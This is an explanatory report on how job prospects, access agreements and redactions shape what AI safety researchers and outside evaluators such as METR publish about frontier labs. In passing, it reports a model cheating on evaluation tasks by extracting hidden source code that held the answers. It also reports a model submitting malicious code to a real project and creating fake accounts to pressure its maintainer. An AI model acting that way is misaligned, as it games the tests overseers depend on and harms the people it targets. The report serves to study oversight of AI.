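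Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the economic research team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. eWeek took the account from WIRED, which relied on four sources and internal documents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI had reportedly become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. The team's head reported to the executive in charge of OpenAI's public affairs. The team did publish a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

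According to DigiconAsia, Kwon replied in an internal memo that OpenAI, because of its leading role, had to develop fixes for AI's risks as well as identify them. That is a reasonable view of what the company should work on, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can look for ways to help displaced workers and also publish its estimate of how many there will be. If it waits until it has a remedy, the public may not see the estimate for a long time.

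Cunningham's complaint was about jobs rather than catastrophe, but safety researchers have described similar limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up his claim to equity rather than promise silence, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He blamed the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in 2024. He was more sympathetic to the company, since he had helped write several versions of its publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable, but he felt the constraints had "become too much".

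Google DeepMind does this too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had tightened its review of research and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, apparently mainly to stop competitors from copying its ideas. Such a rule would delay reassuring and worrying papers alike, so it causes less distortion than one that targets bad news.

### The market for safety jobs

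No lab can fire outside researchers, but many of them could work for one later. Staff move easily between organisations, as the careers of the three people OpenAI fired show. Korbak came from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Cunningham went the other way, from OpenAI to METR.

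The field is small enough that prospective employers can know a candidate's public record. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, roughly 600 of them in technical research. Labs rarely publish how many safety researchers they employ, so the labs' share of these jobs is uncertain. It also depends on whether the count includes engineers who do work such as building filters against misuse.

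Many newcomers enter the field through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced researchers, some of whom work at labs. In a survey of former participants that MATS published in 2024, about half had a job or internship in AI alignment and almost three in ten were doing independent research. Independent researchers often live on grants of a year or less, so they regularly have to think about their next employer. That employer could be a lab, but it could also be a non-profit that values criticism of labs.

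### Evidence from people who joined the firms they judged

Researchers have studied this question in other fields as the "revolving door", the movement of staff between companies and the organisations that judge them.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, who often leave to work for law firms that file patent applications. Within each technical field, the patent office assigns applications more or less without regard to who filed them, so examiners shouldn't systematically get unusually strong applications from their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how often examiners approved applications from the firm that later hired them with how often the same examiners approved other applications. They also looked at how other examiners treated that firm.

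Patent examiners granted over 10% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also generous to other firms in places where they probably wanted to live, and the favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Simply knowing and liking their future employers wouldn't easily explain either pattern. The patents involved later received fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

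In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found something similar among credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. They looked at analysts who went to work for companies they had rated, and compared those ratings with another agency's. If both agencies rate a company BBB and only the departing analyst raises it one notch to BBB+, the gap suggests that something other than the company's finances has changed. On average, analysts inflated their future employer's rating by a fraction of a notch before moving, but didn't inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered.

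Elisabeth Kempf reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Job Rating Game* (2020). She traced the careers of more than 200 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who had assessed securities built from bundles of loans, many of which failed in the financial crisis. Judged by how well their ratings held up, the analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time. Banks apparently wanted skilled analysts, so hoping for a job at one could encourage good work. However, the analysts who were later hired had been no more accurate than their colleagues when rating securities sold by their future employer.

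Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found similar evidence among government lawyers. They followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 cases about false accounting. Those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively than others, perhaps to show their ability. The pattern was weaker among lawyers in Washington, where good relations with defence firms may have mattered more.

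These results are less contradictory than they look, because people were lenient mainly towards the particular firms that might hire them. When they judged everyone else, the prospect of a better job did no visible harm to their work and may have improved it. None of the studies shows whether an examiner deliberately favoured a firm they hoped to join or sincerely came to admire it.

### When a hoped-for job softens or sharpens a statement

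An applicant has most reason to soften a statement when it concerns the lab they want to join, the lab will know who made it, and nobody can easily prove it wrong. Suppose a journalist asks a researcher who is about to apply to Anthropic whether the company's safety policy is adequate. If the researcher thinks it is poor but says "It's a serious attempt, though there's room for improvement", the answer will offend nobody, and no later event will show what the researcher really thought.

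Hoping for a lab job is more likely to sharpen what a researcher says when the statement shows a skill the lab needs and others can check it. A researcher who publishes a way around a model's safeguards, after giving the developer time to respond, embarrasses the developer but also shows that they would be a useful colleague. The analysts Kempf studied were in this position too, because everyone could eventually see which securities had failed.

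Estimates of the probability of human extinction fit neither case well. Events won't settle them in time to help a job application, so they can't show skill the way a rating can. They also aren't about the prospective employer in particular. An applicant may therefore have little reason to raise or lower their estimate, unless a hiring team regards a very high one as unreasonable or a very low one as naive.

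### Labs that hired outspoken critics

Labs have hired people who had already publicly voiced alarm about AI. OpenAI recruited Kokotajlo in 2022, when he was already well known online for expecting powerful and dangerous AI soon. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, less than two weeks after publicly accusing OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety.

Joe Carlsmith's case is the most informative. In the post announcing his move to Anthropic, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic's communications staff had seen the draft, and he still got the job.

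These cases are hard to reconcile with a rule against hiring pessimists. Anthropic in particular seems to have valued Carlsmith's work more than it disliked his conclusions. But Leike had criticised a competitor, which did Anthropic no harm, and Kokotajlo had mostly made forecasts about AI in general. Carlsmith did criticise his future employer, but along with every other company and without accusing it of anything in particular.

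A better test would be whether a lab has hired someone who had publicly accused that lab of misconduct such as skipping a safety evaluation. Such hires may be rare because labs avoid these critics or because the critics don't apply. The public also doesn't see rejections, so if a lab turned down five qualified people for their criticism and hired one famous critic, people would hear only about the hire.

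Famous researchers are a poor guide to the pressure on everyone else, because labs compete to hire them and will tolerate a lot from them. A 24-year-old finishing a training programme has dozens of rivals with similar skills, so a recruiter who finds one candidate slightly annoying can pick another. The pressure to soften a statement is probably strongest on little-known researchers, who also have the least influence on what the public believes.

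### Checks on one person

A reader can find out a good deal about a speaker's job incentives from their public record, and an interviewer can ask for the rest:

1. Is the statement about the speaker's own lab, or one they might join? A university researcher's criticism of OpenAI tells a listener less about their candour if they hope to work at Anthropic.
2. Have they applied for a lab job in the past year, or do they expect to? Few people volunteer this, and a biography that says "independent researcher" won't reveal it.
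3. Did the employer review the statement, and did it ask for changes? For a research paper, the interviewer can also ask whether the team has finished any related study that it hasn't been able to publish.
4. What did the speaker say before the job was in prospect? If someone called a lab's safety policy "dangerously weak" in 2024 and "promising" just before joining in 2026, they should be able to point to a change in the policy or to new evidence.
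5. Have they criticised a specific decision by this lab before and kept their position there? This is better evidence of freedom to speak than any number of general warnings.
6. How easily could they find other work, and does a visa depend on this job?

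## Reading an evaluator's report when the lab controls access

Evaluators who own no lab shares and want no lab job may still have a reason not to annoy a lab, because they need its permission to test models properly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

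### What evaluators need from a lab

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. METR has evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. But such tests come too late to stop the release. Labs also add safeguards to the public version. If a public model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus, a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to explain it or the safeguards blocked the answer, and someone may later find a way around those safeguards.

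A cooperative lab can solve these problems. For a June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Reading this text can help evaluators tell whether a model that fails a test is incapable or isn't trying. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company.

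*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives full access to them and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Most evaluators get black-box access, and often little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some testers told Axios that they also had to share one connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests before the release.

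These limits can make an honest report too reassuring. If a dangerous ability appears only after two weeks of building the right tools around a model, an evaluator with five days will miss it and truthfully report finding no evidence of it.

Labs do have good reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test has ended. Google supported the work, but the risks are real, and METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026. A lab that refuses white-box access may therefore be acting only on security grounds, but this is hard for outsiders to judge because a lab with something to hide could give the same reason.

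### How METR came to work inside the labs

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Earlier that year it had tested GPT-4 and Claude for their developers, and some people came to believe that it audited the labs. In 2024, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Whether it took on such a role in future would depend partly on whether the companies wanted to work with it and gave it the necessary access.

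At the time, the labs gave METR little access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024, when METR published results for GPT-4o, three months after OpenAI released the model. Other evaluators also seem to have had little early access. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of engineering support from its staff. METR was also short of staff, but thought the labs' limited willingness to share was the bigger obstacle.

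The relationship is much closer now. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. Employees may still be cautious, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers weeks before the announcement, after some of them had worked closely with outside groups.

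METR doesn't take payment from labs for these assessments, and IT之家 reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. It can afford to refuse this money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Labs therefore have little direct financial power over METR, but they can take away its access.

### Five questions to ask of a report

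A reader can learn a good deal about an evaluator's freedom from the terms of its work:

1. Who chose the evaluator?
2. Who paid, whether in money or in free use of the models?
3. Who could edit or redact the report?
4. What may the evaluator publish without the lab's consent?
5. Can the lab withdraw access?

The table below gives the answers to these questions for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the external reviews that Anthropic describes in version 3.4 of its scaling policy. The *Independent Assessment* examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

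| Question | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR on Anthropic's research | Reviews under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose? | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic, with the approval of its trustees |
| Who paid? | METR's donors; OpenAI supplied access | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | The policy leaves this open, but bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic |
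| Who could edit or redact? | OpenAI had to approve the whole report | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Reviewers must leave out confidential information |
| What could the evaluator publish freely? | Anything based only on public information | Its main conclusions about risk, and whether redactions affected its findings | Everything else, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct |
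| Can the lab withdraw access? | Yes, it is voluntary | Yes, it is voluntary | Anthropic can choose another reviewer next time, and its board can change the policy |

### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR disclosed the same requirement in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model.

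The approved report is unflattering. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made it hard to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

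METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected bad behaviour by the model and told METR about it. Both judgments seem reasonable, but they depend on information from the company being evaluated, and METR could not account for incidents that OpenAI had missed or withheld. A lab therefore influences a report through the information it provides, well before anyone reviews the draft.

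### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

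Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The published benchmark results leave the size of the speedup uncertain. In its main analysis, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. A reader who accepts "about twice" has to trust METR's interpretation of documents the public can't see. METR wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

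Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so two competent evaluators could read the same evidence differently. If one of them publishes only a verdict, the other can't check the reasoning for mistakes. This would be a problem even if METR were perfectly independent.

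A later report may tell the public more, under terms that Anthropic announced in October and that Сизов (2026) quotes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The assessment of research speed began in August, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it, so it presumably ran under older terms. A reader should check the terms of each report, even when the same evaluator is assessing the same lab.

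### External reviewers under Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's policy gives external reviewers more freedom than METR had in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. These reviewers comment on the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are. They get each report within a week of the board receiving it, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and to judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

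The policy requires such a review only when two conditions are met. Anthropic must have concluded that a model can do the work of its researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, and the report must omit so much that an outside expert couldn't judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or trustees decide whether the report omits that much. But the trustees can request a review at any time, and METR has already reviewed several of the company's reports.

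Reviewers do not qualify if they have a financial interest in Anthropic or family, romantic or housing ties with its staff, but ordinary friendships are acceptable. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for financial auditors.

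The policy also says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on labs continuing to work with them. Donors provide most of METR's revenue, but its reputation is harder to separate from the labs. Journalists and governments listen to METR partly because it has seen things that others haven't. An evaluator that lost access to every lab could keep publishing, but fewer people might pay attention.

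### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of a mathematics benchmark

A lab can also pay for a test without the public knowing. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement, in an updated version of its paper.

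A contractor for Epoch complained in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had promised verbally not to train its models on them.

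There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. To check, Epoch kept a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI couldn't see. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The difference from OpenAI's announced result doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because that result was for a version that used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the problem set. But readers in December could not have allowed for OpenAI's role in the benchmark, which they thought was independent. Epoch's contract had kept the relationship secret, much as OpenAI's old departure agreements had kept their ban on criticism secret.

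A reader needs to know who paid for the evaluation, whether the lab saw the test in advance, and whether the evaluator was free to disclose its arrangement with the lab.

### What happens when auditors depend on the companies they judge

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide the clearest evidence that dependence can corrupt an evaluation. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements as a check, and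 in the second year the auditors also earned more for accuracy.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest firms. The factories in the new system also reduced their pollution.

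The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the checks. The comparison with AI is also limited, because the Gujarat auditors were selling a certificate in a market where a strict auditor would lose customers, while METR's staff don't take the labs' money and many of them joined because they worry about AI. Still, the Gujarat results show that requiring an outside audit can achieve very little if the audited company chooses the auditor.

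Like the participants in the Texas lawsuit experiments, auditors can become biased without lying. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), the psychologists Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked people to estimate the value of a fictional company. Some advised the seller, who wanted a high price, and others advised the buyer. They all read the same information, and the researchers later offered rewards for accurate private estimates, but those estimates still favoured the advisers' own side.

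In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore reported that the private estimates of the sellers' auditors averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. In another study, the researchers gave 139 professional auditors descriptions of ambiguous accounting decisions. The auditors were about 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts if they imagined being hired by the company rather than by an outside investor.

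An evaluator who works in a lab's office for eleven weeks could come to see ambiguous evidence in a similar way. But METR's staff also answer to donors and colleagues who expect them to find problems, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The role-playing experiments involved single decisions, so they don't show what happens to evaluators who expect to need the same lab's cooperation for years.

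### Whether critical stock analysts lose access

Stock analysts are a closer comparison in this respect. They publish opinions on whether investors should buy a company's shares, and they want to talk to its managers. *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015), a survey of 365 analysts by Lawrence Brown, Andrew Call and colleagues, found that private conversations with managers were a very useful source for earnings forecasts, more useful than the analysts' own primary research.

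In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006), Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto looked for signs that company managers gave more information to analysts who recommended their stock. They compared how the accuracy of analysts' earnings forecasts changed after favourable and unfavourable recommendations. Accuracy improved more after favourable ones in the years before October 2000, when a US rule banned companies from giving important information to selected analysts. They found no such advantage afterwards.

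The rule didn't stop companies from favouring friendly analysts in other ways. In *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008), William Mayew found that when managers discussed their results with analysts, those with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company became less likely to get to ask one. A strong reputation gave critical analysts some protection.

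These are correlations, and other explanations are possible. For example, an analyst who likes a company may study it more closely or try harder to ask a question. But enthusiasm alone does not easily explain the change after the 2000 rule. The studies suggest that companies reward friendly analysts with access, and that a legal duty to treat analysts equally can reduce that reward.

They also suggest which AI evaluators are most at risk of losing access. A lab that suddenly excluded a well-known evaluator like METR would have to explain why, but a three-person group could lose its early access without anyone outside the field noticing.

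### Evaluators who criticised a lab and kept their access

METR has repeatedly published findings that a lab would not have wanted. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR thought the company's survey of how people used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

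Anthropic continued to work with METR. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. By then METR also had staff in Anthropic's offices.

One of those reviews, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was also critical. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too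 low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

METR used one of the private indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. The public statement was literally true, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the private report supported. Outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions and could describe the difference.

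The UK AI Security Institute also published unwelcome findings about Anthropic. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later tested newer Claude models, which attacked less often. Because the institute had run the July test with live internet access, the episode embarrassed it as well as Anthropic. It may therefore have had a reason to say little apart from any wish to protect Anthropic.

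These cases are good evidence that labs tolerate some serious criticism. Anthropic had publicly promised to accept outside scrutiny, so punishing METR for providing it would have hurt the company. METR's main conclusions were mostly compatible with Anthropic continuing its work. The relationship would be tested more if METR said Anthropic should stop a profitable release.

### Why published criticism can't reveal what is missing

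A report that contains criticism may still leave out the worst finding. If one evaluator finds six problems and publishes them all, while another finds twelve and publishes the six mildest, both reports contain six criticisms. The second could even look more independent if its wording is sharper. Readers would have to know everything each evaluator found to tell which report was complete.

Some findings never reach a draft, so nobody needs to redact them. An evaluator worried about access might not ask for a sensitive set of records, or might choose a test that the lab is likely to pass. Even the evaluator might later remember either choice as a sensible use of limited time.

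The public also sees more from evaluators who keep their access than from those who lose it. If a lab dropped one evaluator out of five for being too critical, the remaining four could all report truthfully that the lab had never punished them. Readers could learn little from their experience about how the lab treats harsher critics.

Former evaluators can provide some of the missing evidence, because they no longer need access to the labs' models. Chan told Axios that short test periods and limited connections seemed to result partly from evaluators' dependence on the companies' goodwill. He described pressure that affected testing conditions, but the article doesn't report that METR suppressed any findings.

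Evaluators can also make omissions easier to detect. They could publish a list of planned tests before they start, then explain which ones they didn't run and why. They could also report each access request the lab refused. METR's table of redacted evidence partly does this by showing readers what kind of material is missing.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

Labs could pool their payments in a common fund run by an independent body, which would hire the evaluators. This resembles part of the Gujarat experiment and would help most where evaluators charge labs. It would do less for METR, which already refuses payment, but the fund could still pay for computing time so that evaluators wouldn't need to accept free use of a model from the company they are judging.

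**Random assignment.** Evaluators have less reason to develop a reputation for leniency if labs can't choose them. But very few organisations can test a frontier model for, say, the ability to help build a biological weapon, and if only three qualify, a lab will soon know them all. Evaluators also need time to learn a lab's internal systems, and changing evaluators often would waste much of that time. Labs could instead keep their usual evaluator while an independent body picks another at random to repeat some of the tests. This would copy the checks in Gujarat without starting every assessment from scratch.

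Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners for writing a critical report, while Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A legal right of access could eliminate this difference. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access.

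Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers also agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code doesn't define in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to clarify it, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. If evaluators stated the level they had received, readers could more easily recognise a superficial test. The code still doesn't give any particular evaluator a right to enter a lab.

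A legal right to access would probably reduce the pressure on evaluators the most, because labs could no longer exclude them. The evidence from stock analysts supports this. But government evaluators face other pressures. A government that wants a lab to build data centres in its country may not want its own institute to embarrass the company, and a new government could cut the institute's budget. The law would also have to protect the evaluator's right to publish, since deep access is of limited use to the public if the results stay secret.

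A **safe harbour** is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test a model in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection. Many companies' terms of service prohibited testing that safety researchers do, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

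This is the cheapest of the four remedies, and it could protect thousands of researchers who have no relationship with a lab. It would not give them unreleased models or internal records, so it would not have let anyone compare the two versions of Anthropic's August report. But independent researchers could check some of what the favoured evaluators publish. If they found a serious danger within a week of a model's release, and an evaluator with early access had reported nothing similar, readers could ask the evaluator whether it had missed the problem, run out of time or been unable to publish it.

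## What an employee's silence does and does not show

Most people who work at a frontier lab, or have left one, never comment publicly on its safety. Some observers assume that these people have no complaints, while others suspect that a contract is keeping them quiet. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, helps show how much either side can conclude from this silence.

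### Bayes' rule and one silent employee

The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is the same as even odds, or 1 to 1, and 75% is the same as 3 to 1. Evidence changes the odds like this:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let A stand for "this employee is alarmed about safety at the lab" and S for "this employee has not criticised the lab's safety in public". P(S | A) means the probability of S if A is true. In symbols, the rule is:

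P(A | S) / P(not A | S) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(S | A) / P(S | not A)]

A ratio above 1 makes alarm more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an employee who is free to speak has a 50% chance of being alarmed. Of the alarmed employees, 30% would criticise the lab publicly, as would 2% of the others, perhaps because of a grudge. So 70% of alarmed employees would stay silent, compared with 98% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. Multiplying the even starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.71 to 1, so silence lowers the probability that the employee is alarmed from 50% to about 42%.

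Now suppose the employee has signed a binding nondisparagement agreement, and only 3% of alarmed employees and 0.2% of the rest would speak despite it. Alarmed employees are then about 0.97 times as likely to stay silent as the rest (0.97/0.998), and the probability that a silent employee is alarmed stays at about 49%. Silence under such an agreement is therefore almost no evidence of whether the employee is alarmed.

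Observers often don't know whether an agreement exists. If they give even odds that it does, they should average the silence rates for the two cases. An alarmed employee then stays silent 83.5% of the time, and an employee who isn't alarmed 98.9%. The ratio of these rates is about 0.84, and the probability that a silent employee is alarmed is about 46%.

Public criticism is much stronger evidence than silence. In this example, an alarmed employee is 15 times as likely to speak out as one who is not alarmed, with or without an agreement, so hearing an employee criticise the lab would raise the probability that they are alarmed from 50% to 94%.

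All of these figures concern criticism of the lab. An agreement does little to explain silence about the risk from AI in general.

Philosophers have often called it a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has argued for it. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) uses Bayesian reasoning to defend this inference under certain conditions. An employee's silence supports the inference only if alarmed people speak more often than others do. The inference gets weaker as that difference shrinks, and an agreement restricting what employees can say shrinks it a great deal.

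### Twenty silent colleagues

An observer's error about one silent person is small, but it grows quickly as the observer counts more silent people. The table covers a hypothetical case in which twenty people have left the same team and none has spoken. Either all of them are alarmed by what they saw there or none is. The table uses the same rates as before and again starts at even odds.

| What the observer assumes | Probability of alarm after one person's silence | Probability of alarm after twenty people's silence |
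|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an agreement | 42% | 0.1% |
| Each person separately has a 50% chance of an agreement | 46% | 3% |
| There is a 50% chance of one agreement that covers everyone | 46% | 25% |
| Everyone has an agreement | 49% | 36% |

An observer who doesn't know about the agreements multiplies 0.71 by itself twenty times and becomes almost certain that nothing is wrong. Before May 2024, many outsiders thinking about OpenAI's former staff were in this position.

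An observer who knows that agreements are common may still go wrong by treating each person as an independent witness. This gives a probability of alarm of 3%, which is far too low if the company gives everyone the same contract. In that case there are only two possibilities to average:

- If there is no agreement, the chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.08% if they are alarmed and 67% if they aren't.
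- If there is an agreement, the chance is 54% if they are alarmed and 96% if they aren't.

The averages are about 27% and 81%, a ratio of roughly one to three, so the probability of alarm is 25%. Twenty silences also raise the probability that the agreement exists from 50% to 69%, because so many people rarely all stay quiet by chance.

Even 25% may be too low, because former colleagues can have other reasons for silence in common besides their contract. They may have consulted the same lawyer, or each may be waiting for someone better known to speak first. The more their reasons overlap, the less evidence the whole group's silence provides beyond that of one person.

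### Silence as a sign of hidden alarm

In every row of the table, silence makes it less likely that a person is alarmed. An agreement like OpenAI's weakens this evidence but doesn't reverse it, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the news about those agreements that quiet former staff have something terrible to reveal.

Signing an agreement is evidence of alarm only if alarmed people are more likely to sign. OpenAI asked departing staff in general to sign one. If 95% of alarmed staff and 95% of the rest did so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a signature is no evidence of whether the signer was alarmed. Signing might even be slight evidence against alarm, since some alarmed people refuse on principle, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. If 90% of alarmed staff and 98% of the rest signed, learning that someone had signed would lower the probability that they were alarmed from 50% to 48%.

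A signature is stronger evidence of alarm if a company offers the terms mainly to people with complaints. Anthropic's concealed agreements may have had a little of this effect, because most came with severance pay and so probably went mainly to people who had lost their jobs. If 60% of alarmed leavers and 20% of the rest signed, a signature would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the probability of alarm from 50% to 75%. The signer's later silence would lower it only to 74%. These figures probably overstate the effect at a real lab, since many people who leave on bad terms are angry about their manager or their pay and have no view on safety.

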